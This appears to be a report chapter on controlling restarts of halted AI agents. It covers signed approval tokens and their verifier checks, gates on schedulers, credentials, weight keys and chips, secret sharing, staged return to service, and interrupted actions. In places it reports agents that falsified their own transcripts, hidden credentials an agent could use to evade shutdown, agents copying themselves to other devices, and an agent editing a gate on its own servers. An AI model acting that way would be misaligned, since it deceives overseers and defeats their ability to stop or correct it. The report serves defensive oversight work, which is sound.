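*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a design similar to this token, called an "Accountability Proof Block", for agents that have halted and can't decide for themselves whether to continue.

The design assumes the system has a fixed baseline, A₀, describing what it may do, and a monitor that estimates how far its behavior has drifted from it. The system halts when its checks on itself fail. If the drift falls back below a threshold within a set period, Fernandez calls the halt transient, and an automatic recovery loop may resume the work. If the drift stays at or above the threshold for the whole period, the halt is persistent, and a person has to decide how to proceed because the system isn't allowed to change its own baseline.

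The block has three parts, written (E, D, σ):

- E is the system's evidence. It consists of a hash of the baseline, the estimated drift, the time tₑ at which the system assembled the evidence, a random event identifier, a hash of the agent's record of actions up to then, and a cause chosen from a fixed list.
- D is the person's decision. It consists of her identity, the decision, her rationale and the scope.
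- σ is her signature over E and D joined together.

If she signed only D, somebody could attach her approval to evidence from a different halt. If she signed only E, somebody could change her refusal into an approval.

The approver has three possible decisions. RESUME allows one resumption within the stated scope, DENY permanently bars the action in question, and RECALIBRATE allows a change to the baseline. A permanent bar seems too strong after an emergency halt, since an approver who refuses this week's repair might reasonably accept next month's.

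A verifying program then makes five checks.

| Check | What must be true | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | The signature matches the named person's public key | Forgery and tampering |
| V2 | The person is on the register of approvers | Approval by a stranger |
| V3 | Her key was active at tₑ | Use of a key revoked before then |
| V4 | tₑ is within 300 seconds of the verifier's clock | Use of an old approval |
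| V5 | The verifier hasn't accepted this event identifier before | Repeated use of a recent approval |

V5 stops an approval from being used repeatedly during the five minutes that V4 allows, and V4 means the verifier doesn't have to store every identifier forever. Adams and colleagues describe the same combination for time stamps, in which the requester keeps every hash it has sent during a moving window. The record has to last at least as long as the window. Fernandez's verifier stores identifiers for its current session, so a restart within the five minutes could erase the list.

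The version for several approvers replaces the single signature with a list of signatures, each covering the same E and D. The block is valid if at least k different people on the register have signatures that pass V1, V2, V3 and V5. Each approver can sign on her own device without coordinating with the others, and someone with fewer than k keys can't produce a valid block.

Other cryptographic methods let a group produce one joint signature, which is shorter but may not reveal who took part. Separate signatures are better for a release because investigators may later want to ask each approver why she signed. In Fernandez's version, however, everyone signs the same decision block, which has room for only one rationale, so an approver with her own reasons would have to record them elsewhere.

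The block also has no hash of the software that will run next. Its evidence describes the system that halted, which is enough if that system resumes unchanged. After a repair, however, the operator could start a different version from the one the approvers signed for, and all five checks would still pass.

Fernandez states that the block provides accountability rather than access control. The block will pass verification even if an approver with a valid key signs a malicious decision, or if a thief signs it with a stolen key. In the version for several approvers, the thief would need k stolen keys.

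### What the experiments tested

Fernandez first ran a simulated agent ten times for 1,000 steps each, and it halted 3,812 times. Automatic recovery ended 2,012 of those halts, and signed decisions ended the other 1,800.

A program, not a human, made all 1,800 of those decisions. It read the estimated drift and signed for an approver called Alice, with instructions to resume below 0.40, deny from 0.40 and recalibrate from 0.70. It resumed every time. When Fernandez repeated the runs with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.32, the program again signed 1,800 decisions, but only 1,037 were to resume. It denied 727 and recalibrated 36. The signatures verified equally well under both rules, so the checks did not show which rule was better.

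A program also always answers, whereas a human approver might be asleep or unsure, and the halt would then last until she decided. Fernandez's proof that every halt ends in either automatic recovery or a signed block assumes that somebody with a key signs. The simulation required about 180 decisions per 1,000 steps, and a person facing that many would soon stop reading the requests. Kodathala and colleagues require a limit on approval requests for this reason, so that an agent can't get its way by asking repeatedly.

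About 53% of the halts ended automatically, without anyone's approval. Automatic recovery may suit a brief loss of monitoring, but the agent should not be able to restart automatically after the 02:10 halt, however quickly its drift figure recovers.

In the second experiment, Fernandez made 200 signed blocks and attacked each in nine ways, which also happens to give 1,800 cases. The verifier caught them all. Five of the nine attacks changed a piece of the system's evidence, two forged the signature, and one replaced the approver's name. The last presented an unaltered block 360 seconds after its evidence time, a minute past the limit.

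This is a useful test of the code but weak evidence about the design. The first eight attacks fail because the signature no longer matches, and Fernandez acknowledges that the main guarantees rest on known properties of the signature method. Repeating each attack 200 times adds little, because the same check gives the same answer each time. Only the name swap altered the decision block. No attack changed DENY to RESUME or widened the scope, the changes an attacker would most want to make. The signature covers both fields, so the verifier would almost certainly have detected these changes.

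In a related test, the register held the wrong public key for Alice, and the verifier rejected all 1,000 of her genuine approvals. That failure is safe, but an attacker who could add a key to the register would choose one whose private half they held, and their signatures would then pass as Alice's. Protecting the register therefore matters as much as the signatures do. Fernandez's design makes it read-only for the running system and requires a signed decision to change it.

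To test approvals by several people, Fernandez ran 7,000 events, 1,000 in each of seven situations, with up to three approvers.

| Situation | Result each time |
|---|---|
| One, two or three valid signatures, with the same number required | Accepted |
| One signature where two were required | Rejected |
| Two signatures where three were required | Rejected |
| One valid signature and one forged, with two required | Rejected |
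| The same approver counted twice, with two required | Rejected |

The last two rows show attempts to get a two-person approval with only one person's key, and all 2,000 failed. But the experiment didn't test a rule like three of five, in which some approvers needn't sign. Suppose a token has three valid signatures and somebody attaches a fourth made of random characters. The token should pass by Fernandez's definition, because three valid signatures are enough. If a gate rejected any token with an invalid signature, anybody able to attach one could block every release. A company should test this case before relying on the gate.

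The most informative result is that the five-minute limit alone does not prevent replays. Fernandez submitted one valid block 1,000 times within the limit. With V5 switched off, the verifier accepted all 1,000 submissions, of which 999 were replays. With V5 on, it accepted the first and rejected the other 999.

In another test, 16 threads (parallel parts of a program) submitted 800 blocks at once, and the verifier accepted each exactly once. Every block had a different identifier, so the test couldn't show whether two threads can both get the same identifier accepted, though Fernandez takes it as evidence that they can't. The code uses a lock that should prevent such double acceptance, and sending the same block from all 16 threads would have tested the lock.

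### Time to decide, and revoked keys

The 300-second limit starts when the system assembles its evidence. If it did that at 02:10, approval would have to come by 02:15, when the investigation had barely begun. The approvers of the 40-server release signed more than five days later. The limit was never a problem for Fernandez's programmed approver because it could sign almost at once.

The company could have the system assemble fresh evidence once the approvers have finished reading. The three approvers would then have to check the new hashes and sign, and the operator would have to submit the result, all within five minutes. In the example, the first and third signatures are more than four hours apart. The approvers could arrange to be at their desks together, but one slow phone would force everyone to start again, and the time limit would make careful checking harder.

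Raising the limit to a week would solve that problem but expose another. V3 checks whether the approver's key was active at the evidence time, and the verifier can't determine when she signed because the block doesn't record it. Suppose the evidence time is 02:10 on Thursday. On Friday the head of operations reports a stolen laptop, and the company revokes her key. On Monday the thief uses that key to sign. V3 accepts the signature because the key was active on Thursday, even though Fernandez intends the verifier to reject anything signed after a revocation.

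With a limit of 300 seconds, this gap can last at most five minutes, so the short limit mostly hides the fault. However, the definition for several approvers leaves out V4, and taken literally it has no age limit. The design lets the verifier flag a block whose signer later lost her key, and a strict gate could refuse every flagged block, but Fernandez still counts such blocks as valid. None of the experiments on forged, replayed or multi-approver blocks used a revoked key.

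The release token avoids this by recording the evidence, signing and expiry times separately. The approvers can spend five days reviewing the evidence, and the token can still expire within hours of their signatures. When the thief signs on Monday, the gate rejects the token because its time stamp is later than the revocation.

A time stamp doesn't help if a thief signs with a stolen key before anyone notices the theft. Adams and colleagues mention that a policy can give signers a period in which to report a stolen key, and that a signature may not be certain until that period ends. The company could wait an hour after the third signature and phone each approver to ask whether she signed. The gate's check that every key is still valid would then catch any theft reported during that hour. A signature from last year can still be good evidence of what someone approved, but the gate shouldn't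 start anything based on a signature whose key the company has since revoked.

### Authentic approvals and justified ones

If the billing manager had not noticed the second connection in her database's log, three approvers might have signed while part of the agent's activity was still unexplained. Every hash would still have matched, and every signature would have been valid. The approval would have been authentic, since it came from the right people, but the evidence would not have justified it.

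*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes proving that a key authorised something from proving that a person understood and intended the result. It argues that more cryptography can't close this gap. Kodathala and colleagues add that a person can still approve something harmful even when the screen shows accurate information.

Fernandez's block has another weakness, because the system supplies the evidence that the person signs. The hash of the agent's record doesn't show that the record was true. The agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face falsified parts of some of their transcripts, and an honest approver who signed a block built on one of those would have signed a false account. Fernandez considers whether a compromised system could forge a person's signature, but not whether it could mislead the person into giving a real one. The evidence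 hash in the release token should therefore cover the investigator's file, including the network records and the database log, rather than the agent's own account.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) offers a partial answer by proposing that important actions carry a compact proof that they meet a stated condition. This could help with some claims in a release. "No firewall rule on these 40 servers allows a connection to the billing database" is precise enough for a program to check, so the gate could require proof of it. Nobody can state "the repaired agent leaves stray credentials alone" that precisely, so a person has to judge whether the evidence for it, 150 clean replays, is enough.

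An authentic approval is still useful because it prevents a release that nobody approved, and because investigators will know whom to ask if the release goes wrong.

### Certificates for continuing operation

A release token permits only one restart. By contrast, *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate that would have to remain valid for as long as a system operates. An assessor would score a particular use of an AI system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The system would have to reach a set threshold on each of the five, so high accuracy could not make up for the lack of an off switch.

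Like the token, the resulting certificate lists the permitted use, any conditions and an expiry date, and includes a hash of the evidence behind the decision. It also identifies the policy version the assessor applied, which would be useful to include in the token if the company's release rules are likely to change. The certificate has no nonce because hospitals, insurers and regulators are meant to check it repeatedly.

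The main difference is revocation. Saparning treats authorisation as "a continuing state", which the issuer can suspend or withdraw after a serious incident, a change to the system beyond its approved scope, a change in the thresholds or the discovery that some of the evidence was wrong. A public log would record each revocation. With a release token, the only remedy for a problem found after the restart is another halt.

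No experiments support the proposal, and its scoring rule needs correcting. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but approves systems that score at or above the threshold. Taken literally, this rule makes a more dangerous system more likely to pass. Saparning presumably means that a higher score is safer, as other passages imply, but a program would apply the rule as written.

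Revocation also works only if the system's gate receives notice of it. An attacker or an ordinary network fault could cut the 40 servers off from the revocation log. If the gates keep accepting certificates when they can't reach the log, the agent can keep running on one that the issuer withdrew days ago. If they reject certificates in that case, every network fault stops the updates. A certificate that lasts one hour and renews automatically is a reasonable compromise, since a short fault does no harm and a revoked agent can't run for more than another hour. People couldn't sign 24 renewals a day, so a program would have to issue them, and each renewal would mean only that nobody had reported a problem.

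That isn't enough to restart a system after an emergency halt, and Saparning sets out no separate procedure for reinstating a suspended certificate. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes that an outside body certify how independently an agent acts, notes that a change to the agent or its surroundings can invalidate the certificate. The repair to the 40-server agent changes the agent's instructions and also changes its surroundings by blocking a network route. The halt should therefore cancel any certificate the agent held, and the renewal program should issue a new one only after the gate accepts a release token for the repaired version.

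## Blocking any restart that lacks a valid token

If somebody logs in to one of the 40 servers and starts the agent by hand, it will run even if the three approvers haven't signed, unless something it needs is missing. How well a gate works therefore depends on what it withholds, and on whether the agent or an impatient employee can get that some other way.

A company could train its model to refuse all work without a valid token, but anyone able to train the model further could easily remove the refusal. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of controlling deployed AI systems and concluded that further training removes controls built into the model, while controls on the platform around it can survive. The ratings are judgments rather than test results, though a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

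The gate also has to run where the agent can't change it. An agent that installs software usually has administrator rights on the servers it updates, so it could edit a gate running there. The July agents that controlled OpenAI's package server could have opened any gate running on it. The company should keep the 40 servers' credentials on a separate machine where the agent has no account.

### Four places for a gate

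| What the gate withholds | Who controls it | What it stops | What it leaves running | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A place in the job scheduler | The team that runs the servers | New copies waiting for a server | Copies already running, and any that someone starts by hand | An administrator deletes the setting |
| Network access and credentials | The security team and the owners of each service | The agent's access to other systems | The agent's own computation, and its changes to local files | The agent has a credential or route that nobody knows about |
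| The key that decrypts the model weights | Whoever runs the key store | Loading the model on a machine | Copies that have already loaded it | Someone keeps an unencrypted copy |
| The chip's permission to compute | Whoever signs the chip's licences | All work on the chip, including other programs | Work under a licence already issued, and chips without the feature | A thief steals the signing key |

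A job scheduler decides which server runs which program. Kubernetes, widely used software for managing programs across many servers, has a suitable setting, described in *Pod Scheduling Readiness*. A new pod (one or more programs that Kubernetes runs as a unit) can carry a list of gates, and the scheduler leaves the pod waiting until the list is empty. But gates can be added only when a pod is created, so the duty engineer couldn't have added one to the running copies at 02:10. She would have had to stop them and make sure every replacement had a gate when it was created.

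Anyone with permission to edit the pod's description can also remove its gates, and Kubernetes doesn't require a signature. The company could reserve that permission for a program that checks release tokens. Kubernetes' *KEP-3521*, the design proposal for this feature, warns that a faulty program may fail to remove a gate and leave pods waiting, which would be inconvenient but not dangerous after an emergency halt.

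Withholding network access and credentials is a better main gate for the 40 servers, because an agent that started anyway couldn't log in to anything. Companies can already buy tools for this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that is the seller's own claim. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may also have credentials or accounts that no human knows about. Making credentials expire after an hour would limit the damage from any that investigators missed.

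The company can withhold the key to the weights only if it holds the weights itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the same control on a much larger scale, in which AI chips would encrypt weights during training and an oversight body would control the keys. Researchers could still train and test a model inside an authorised environment, so the paper also proposes limits on computing power.

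A scheduler gate would be an easy second layer to add for the 40 servers. It should have a different administrator from the credential gate, because otherwise one stolen account could open both.

### Releasing a key to a measured machine

Suppose the company runs the agent's model on a machine of its own, which all 40 copies call. It stores the weights encrypted and keeps the key in a key broker, a program on another machine that hands out secrets under set conditions. Once three approvers have signed the token, the release takes place as follows:

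1. Measure the machine. As it starts, protected hardware records hashes of the startup software. The hardware signs the hashes together with a nonce from the broker, which shows that the evidence is new. The broker compares the hashes with those the company expects.
2. Verify the token. The broker makes the gate's usual five checks.
3. Deliver the key. The broker records the token's nonce as used, then encrypts the key so that only the measured machine can read it.
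4. Start the approved version. The startup software decrypts the weights into protected memory and hashes the model, instructions and settings again. If they match the token, it waits for the operator's start command.
5. Remove the key on a new halt. The broker refuses further requests, and the machine erases both the key and the decrypted weights.

Attestation, the signed evidence in the first step, already protects models from theft. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which describes attestation in general, gives the example of a manufacturer that releases the key to an encrypted model only after a customer's device passes attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Blackwell chips, the protection extends to the weights in the chip's own memory.

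*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Manifold Labs, a computing company, built to rent computers from owners it doesn't trust. Each virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) has its own disk key, which a broker stores with the expected hash of the startup software. If the owner changes any part the hash covers, the broker withholds the key, so the disk stays encrypted and the launch stops.

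Attestation doesn't show that anyone has approved a restart. When the agent used the billing credential, it was running exactly the software that the company had installed. A broker that checked only the hashes would therefore return the key to the halted version on request. NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a guide to open-source key-release software called Trustee, describes a separate policy that controls the release of each secret. That policy is the natural place for the token check, though the company would have to write the check.

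Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone who can edit the policy or the expected hashes can get a different version approved. A repair engineer with an administrator account might do this innocently, to get a late fix running. The company could instead put the expected hashes in the token, so that three approvers have to sign them.

Evidence can also go out of date immediately, because the machine may change just after the hardware signs. Manifold's system repeats the attestation about every 72 minutes, with a new nonce each time, to decide whether a machine may receive more work. This helps catch tampering but is too slow for a halt. If the company ordered a halt at 02:10 and relied on the next check to enforce it, the agent might run until 03:22. The halt command therefore has to trigger the fifth step directly.

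The fifth step can erase memory before investigators have copied it, and even the owner of this kind of protected machine cannot read its memory. The company should therefore build and test, before any incident, a way to export an encrypted copy of the memory that only the investigators can open. If the export fails during a halt, erasing the key matters more than saving the evidence.

### Restarts that nobody ordered

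Supervisor programs, which restart stopped software, can cause unintended restarts. Kubernetes' *Container Restarts* gives "Always" as the default restart policy for a container (a packaged program), so Kubernetes restarts it whenever it ends, whatever the reason. It does this on the same server without going through the scheduler, so a scheduler gate alone wouldn't have kept the agent off.

Disconnecting a server can also cause a restart. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, when a server dies or loses its connection, Kubernetes marks all the pods on it as failed. Another program, which keeps a set number of copies running, may then start replacements elsewhere. If the engineer unplugged one server's network cable, the original copy could keep running on that server while a new one started on a healthy server. The halt command should therefore set the required number of copies to zero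 before it stops or disconnects anything.

Restoring power can have the same result. Many servers turn on when the electricity returns, load the operating system and start every program on a list. If the agent is on that list and its credentials are on the disk, it will start running again before anyone arrives. If the gate supplies credentials only to memory, the power cut erases them and the agent has to request them again. However, the gate must keep its record of the halt on disk, or it may lose the instruction to keep the agent off.

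A strict gate would also block routine restarts after an approved release. Because the token is single-use, a power cut a week later would leave the agent needing three new signatures to restart. The renewable certificate could cover these restarts, including those after a crash, because only an emergency halt would cancel it.

The gate should fail closed, meaning that a fault in the gate leaves the agent off. It should refuse a restart if it can't read the halt record, reach the list of revoked keys or verify the machine. Trustee refuses by default when a machine presents no valid hardware evidence, and a refusal is the expected result of the test in NVIDIA's guide. The company should test its own gate the same way, by trying to start a harmless program without a token, and repeat the test after a simulated power cut.

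If a gate fails closed, the company can't restart anything while the gate is down, which is about nine hours a year for a gate that works 99.9% of the time. Some faults last longer. Manifold's system ties each virtual machine to its owner's internet address, and if the address changes, the machine becomes permanently inaccessible. The 40 servers can tolerate delays, but investigators shouldn't leave their only copy of the evidence on a machine that could become inaccessible. An agent that dispatches ambulances needs an authorised recovery route, designed in advance, rather than a gate that opens whenever it breaks, which would give people a reason to break it.

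### Splitting the key among five people

Whoever administers the key broker may be able to copy the key. Secret sharing reduces this risk by splitting the key into shares, so nobody has the whole key until enough people combine theirs. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a widely used method in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 5, and any three of the five approvers should be able to recover it. The company picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x². It calculates modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Each approver receives the value of f(x) for a different x.

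| Approver | x | 5 + 3x + 2x² | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of operations | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Head of security | 2 | 19 | 2 |
| Billing manager | 3 | 32 | 15 |
| Senior engineer | 4 | 49 | 15 |
| Outside reviewer | 5 | 70 | 2 |

The company then deletes the original key and the two random numbers. To recover the key, the approvers calculate f(0), because every term except the 5 is zero when x is 0. Three points determine a curve of this kind, and for the first three approvers the formula is f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). This gives 3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 15 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. Other groups of three use different multipliers but get the same answer.

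Two shares give no information about the key. If the heads of operations and security combine their shares and guess the third, each of the 17 possible guesses gives a different key; guessing 16, for example, gives 6. A real key would be far too long to guess.

Recovering the key doesn't record who approved the restart, because the result is 5 whichever three people take part. If the billing manager mistypes her share as 14, the result is 4 and the weights won't decrypt, but the calculation doesn't show whose share was wrong. The shares also aren't tied to a particular halt, software version or expiry time, so approvers who combine them to open an old backup also recover the key that starts the agent. Anyone who copies the key at that moment can use it again until the company encrypts the weights with a new key and destroys the old copies.

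Signatures don't have these problems, but a program has to check them, and someone who replaces that program doesn't need a signature. Using both methods makes sense. Five separate key servers could each hold one share and verify the token and the machine before sending its share. An attacker would then have to take over three of the servers, and the signed token would still record who approved the release.

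*EigenAI* (2026) describes part of this arrangement in a system that checks AI outputs by running the same task again. Its key servers send their shares only to a machine that passes attestation. The machine rebuilds the key in memory and erases it when the task ends. To use this for the 40-server agent, the company would have to add the check of the approvers' token.

### Permission enforced by the chip

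A model can't run without computation, so a chip that needs permission to compute would be very hard to get around. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip if its software was out of date or it lacked a required operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically.

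Many of the necessary parts are already on sale. iPhones use similar mechanisms to keep out unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But commercial versions generally aren't built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. In 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to add adequate protection.

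*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the gate across the chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control an operation the chip needs, such as addition or routing data. A block generates a random nonce and sends it to an authoriser, which returns a signed licence for that nonce alone. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when it reaches zero. To bypass the gate, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

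Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million. That is 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip. The block figures are design estimates, not measurements from a finished chip. Petrie acknowledges that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and replacing older chips takes even longer.

The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, so restoring power can't restart the model without a new licence. But the allowance falls only as the chip works. If the duty engineer stopped the model and left the chip on, the chip would keep its remaining allowance, and someone could restart the model without asking the authoriser. To prevent this, the engineer would have to turn the chip off as well. Petrie also suggests licences that last for days, so that a lost connection doesn't stop legitimate work. Refusing to renew such a licence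 would halt a model slowly, but it could still block a restart.

A thief who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends making the key usable only when several independent parties act together, and keeping encrypted backups in different places.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that cloud providers already refuse service to customers, but that off-switches inside chips still need research. It also cites a RAND scheme in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel has sold a product that unlocks chip features in a similar way. After an emergency halt, even 1% may be too much, because a reply that normally takes ten seconds would still arrive in about 17 minutes.

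| Mechanism | Stage of development |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider refuses access | In wide use |
| Key release after attestation | Available, but not hardened against every physical attack |
| Processor's security module restricts use of a model | Demonstrated in November 2023 |
| CNAS operating licence | Proposal that builds partly on existing features |
| Petrie's security blocks | Design |
| Several parties must sign before a training run | Concept with no prototype |

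The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Mithril Security, a start-up, carried out the 2023 demonstration, according to a Wired story excerpted by CNAS (2024). They used an Intel processor's security module.

Even a finished chip licence would be a poor fit for the 40 servers. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) points out that shutting down a whole chip also disrupts other work on it, and the company may run other programs on its chips. The paper adds that earlier proposals mostly guard against people who shouldn't have the chip, whereas the company owns its chips legitimately. Petrie's licence also permits computation in general, so a licensed chip could run the halted version as easily as the repaired one. Petrie leaves licences for particular models to future work.

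A chip can't detect what its computation is for. An hour of installing updates might use as much computation as an hour of searching the billing database. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes signed licences that a chip could enforce without a network connection. The licences would limit something measurable, such as operations or running time, and people elsewhere would decide whether the system had done harm.

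### Copies the gate can't reach

A gate controls only the copies that need something from it. If an employee saved the decrypted weights to a laptop last year, changing the key today won't affect that copy. Ansari notes that nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. If the 40-server agent uses a published model, anyone can download the model again and give it the same instructions.

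Licensed models raise a similar problem. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company licenses a model, trains it further and runs the resulting agent in a rented data centre. The developer's contract limits what the company may build but gives the developer no way to stop the agent, so a gate on the developer's servers would not block a restart. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so a copy could run in smaller facilities that are harder to find than those needed to train it.

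Cutting off the electricity may not work either. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. They also warn that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. If an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and order a shutdown, turning off one building is unlikely to stop it.

Services can still refuse an agent's requests, wherever it runs. The billing database can reject every old credential, and each of the 40 servers can accept update commands only with a credential that the gate issued after the release. A forgotten copy on a laptop then couldn't access the database or update the servers, even if nobody ever found it. It could still do harm through any service that didn't make the same check, so the approvers should treat a release as permission for the copies the company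 knows about, not as evidence that there are no others.

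## Returning to service in stages

The 150 clean replays covered conditions like those on one night, and the repaired agent will encounter different ones on the real servers. The company can limit the damage from anything the replays missed by giving the agent only part of its access at first.

Tuesday's token already sets an outer limit, because its scope names 40 servers and allows connections only to the update source. If the scope were just "release", the agent would get back everything it could reach at 02:10, possibly including access nobody remembered it had. The scope also limits the agent to actions the evidence supports. The approvers saw evidence that the agent can install updates without touching the billing database, but nothing about whether it can safely change firewall rules, so they had no basis for allowing that.

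As written, the token would still let the operator start all 40 copies that afternoon. For a staged return, the officer would write a token that lists only three servers, and the approvers would sign a new token before each larger stage.

AI companies have restored access in stages before. After the July attack, OpenAI first restored a more limited and secure way for models to execute code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations before Fable 5 returned worldwide.

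### The recovery path in *ARC-2*

*ARC-2* deals mainly with robots, but its recovery path would suit other systems. It has four steps:

1. Shadow mode. A person confirms each consequential action before it takes effect.
2. Supervised trial. The system acts under full human oversight, for a set period and on a set range of tasks.
3. Restoration after an audit. Auditors examine how far the system strayed from its certified behavior, what caused the original trouble and whether the repair worked.
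4. Revalidation. A system that lost its authorisation altogether must pass its full certification again, under current conditions.

The approvers for the 40 servers already know the cause, but a later audit is still useful because it can cover how the repaired system behaved in operation.

The fourth step depends on the difference between suspension and revocation. Under *ARC-2*, the authority suspends a system while it investigates, and revokes authorisation if the system can't recover without retraining or new hardware. By that standard, the 40-server agent needs only the first three steps, since new instructions and a network block were enough to repair it. If the company had retrained the model, the approvers should require it to repeat every test, including tests of behavior that had never gone wrong, because retraining can change behavior anywhere.

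*ARC-2* also makes it harder to widen a system's permissions than to narrow them. Evidence of trouble narrows them automatically, while a long run of good results only makes the system eligible for human review. Unexpectedly good results may be a sign of a problem, since an agent that suddenly finishes its updates in half the time might have improved or might be skipping the version checks.

Nobody has tested this path. *ARC-2*, whose publisher develops governance tools commercially, acknowledges that it has no error rates, simulation results or validated thresholds. Existing experiments cover smaller parts of the problem, such as what to do with interrupted requests and which saved state to restore.

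Shadow mode is practical only for a small number of servers, because a person has to confirm every command. If each update takes 30 commands, three servers produce 90 requests for confirmation, which one person can read properly over a few days. All 40 servers would produce 1,200, and the person would probably start approving requests without reading them long before the end.

### Actions interrupted by the halt

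A halt can interrupt an agent after it requests an action but before it learns whether the action happened. Suppose an agent requests a $200 refund for a customer two seconds before a halt. The payment service pays the money, but the agent stops before the confirmation arrives, so its saved record shows only "refund requested". If the agent treats the missing confirmation as a failure when it restarts, it will request the refund again and the customer will receive $400.

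*Permission to Retry* uses a refund like this one to show why an agent needs separate answers to its three questions:

- Does the agent have permission to send a refund now? It had permission before the halt, but that doesn't count. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, calls this the problem of temporal validity, because permissions can change between the start and end of a long task.
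- Could the first request still take effect? It might be waiting in a queue. A search of the payment service's records one minute after the halt could find nothing, and the payment could go through five minutes later.
- Is there evidence that the refund already went through? A receipt or an entry in the service's records would settle this. The agent can have permission to look for one without having permission to pay.

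A common safeguard is to give each request a number and reuse that number for any retry, so that the payment service ignores the repeat. But the service may store these numbers for only a limited time. If it deletes them after 24 hours and the halt lasts five days, it will process the retry as a new refund. The safeguard is therefore least reliable after long halts, which serious investigations require.

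The study put one simulated refund through 14 sequences of events, such as a lost confirmation or a withdrawn permission. It used three kinds of payment service: one that ignored repeated numbers for a limited time, one that could look up past payments, and one that did neither. It tested four restart rules on each combination, using two existing programs for running agent workflows, LangGraph and Temporal, for a total of 336 runs. Both programs gave the same results, so the table shows one program's 42 runs for each rule.

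| Rule after a restart | Passed | Refund correctly completed | Correctly refused | Left unresolved | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send again on the old permission | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 12 with duplicate refunds |
| Check permission, then send again | 36 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 with duplicate refunds |
| Send again with the same number | 31 | 16 | 15 | 0 | 9 with duplicate refunds and 6 sent without current permission, with some overlap |
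| Look for the first refund and never resend | 42 | 21 | 15 | 6 | None |

Checking permission halved the number of runs with duplicate payments but couldn't eliminate them, because an agent that is still allowed to pay can pay twice. The first rule also produced a misleading record, which listed 27 runs as successful, including the 12 with duplicates.

The last rule passed every run partly because it allowed a refund to stay unresolved. In the six runs where this happened, the system kept the money reserved and didn't guess. A real company would then need someone to contact the payment service and confirm that the first request could no longer go through before sending another. When the workflow program had stored the receipt before the interruption, the system could complete the refund even with the service that couldn't look anything up, which is a good reason to save receipts as soon as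 they arrive.

These counts don't show how often duplicates happen in practice, because the researchers chose the 14 sequences. They also wrote the rules, the simulated payment services and the program that judged the results. They didn't use a language model, so the study doesn't show whether a real agent would follow the fourth rule.

Repeating a command like "install version 5" is usually harmless, but repeating "delete the oldest backup" deletes a second backup. An engineer should therefore finish or undo the update on the half-updated server by hand before the first stage, so that the agent doesn't have to guess where it stopped.

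### Choosing a saved state

Undoing the update means choosing an earlier state of the server to restore. The newest one preserves the most work, but it may have failed a check. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* gives the example of an agent editing a document. Version A has been checked and approved. The agent then saves version B, which fails a required check, and soon afterwards a tool breaks down. Restoring the newest version would bring back B, while starting over would lose the work in A.

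A is the better choice if its approval still applies and the next action is allowed. But the approval may have expired during the halt, or an earlier request to another system may still be unresolved even if A is sound, as with the refund. If no saved state meets both conditions, the system shouldn't continue automatically.

The study compared a program that always restored the newest state with one that restored the newest acceptable state. In four scripted cases where the newest state was unacceptable, the first program restored it every time and the second never did. The study repeated the comparison with 20 pairs of runs, using real files and text written by a language model, and got the same result. In all of these runs, the finished work still passed the final check because the later repair had fixed the known fault.

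A correct final document therefore doesn't show that the agent started from an acceptable version. The checks in the 20 pairs tested only for an exact piece of text, such as a heading or a number. A rejected version might contain other faults that such a check would miss and the repair would leave in place.

Another experiment tested whether the system would stop when it should. In 36 runs, it continued in all 12 cases where the rules required it to and stopped in all 24 where they forbade continuing. The researchers supplied the rules for what counted as acceptable, so the perfect scores show that the programs followed those rules, but not that they could judge a saved state themselves.

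Restoring a saved state saves work. When a scripted task failed at its eighth step, starting again took 16 attempts in total, compared with nine when restoring a checkpoint from just before the failure. For a server update that lasts a few minutes, the saving is too small to justify using a doubtful state.

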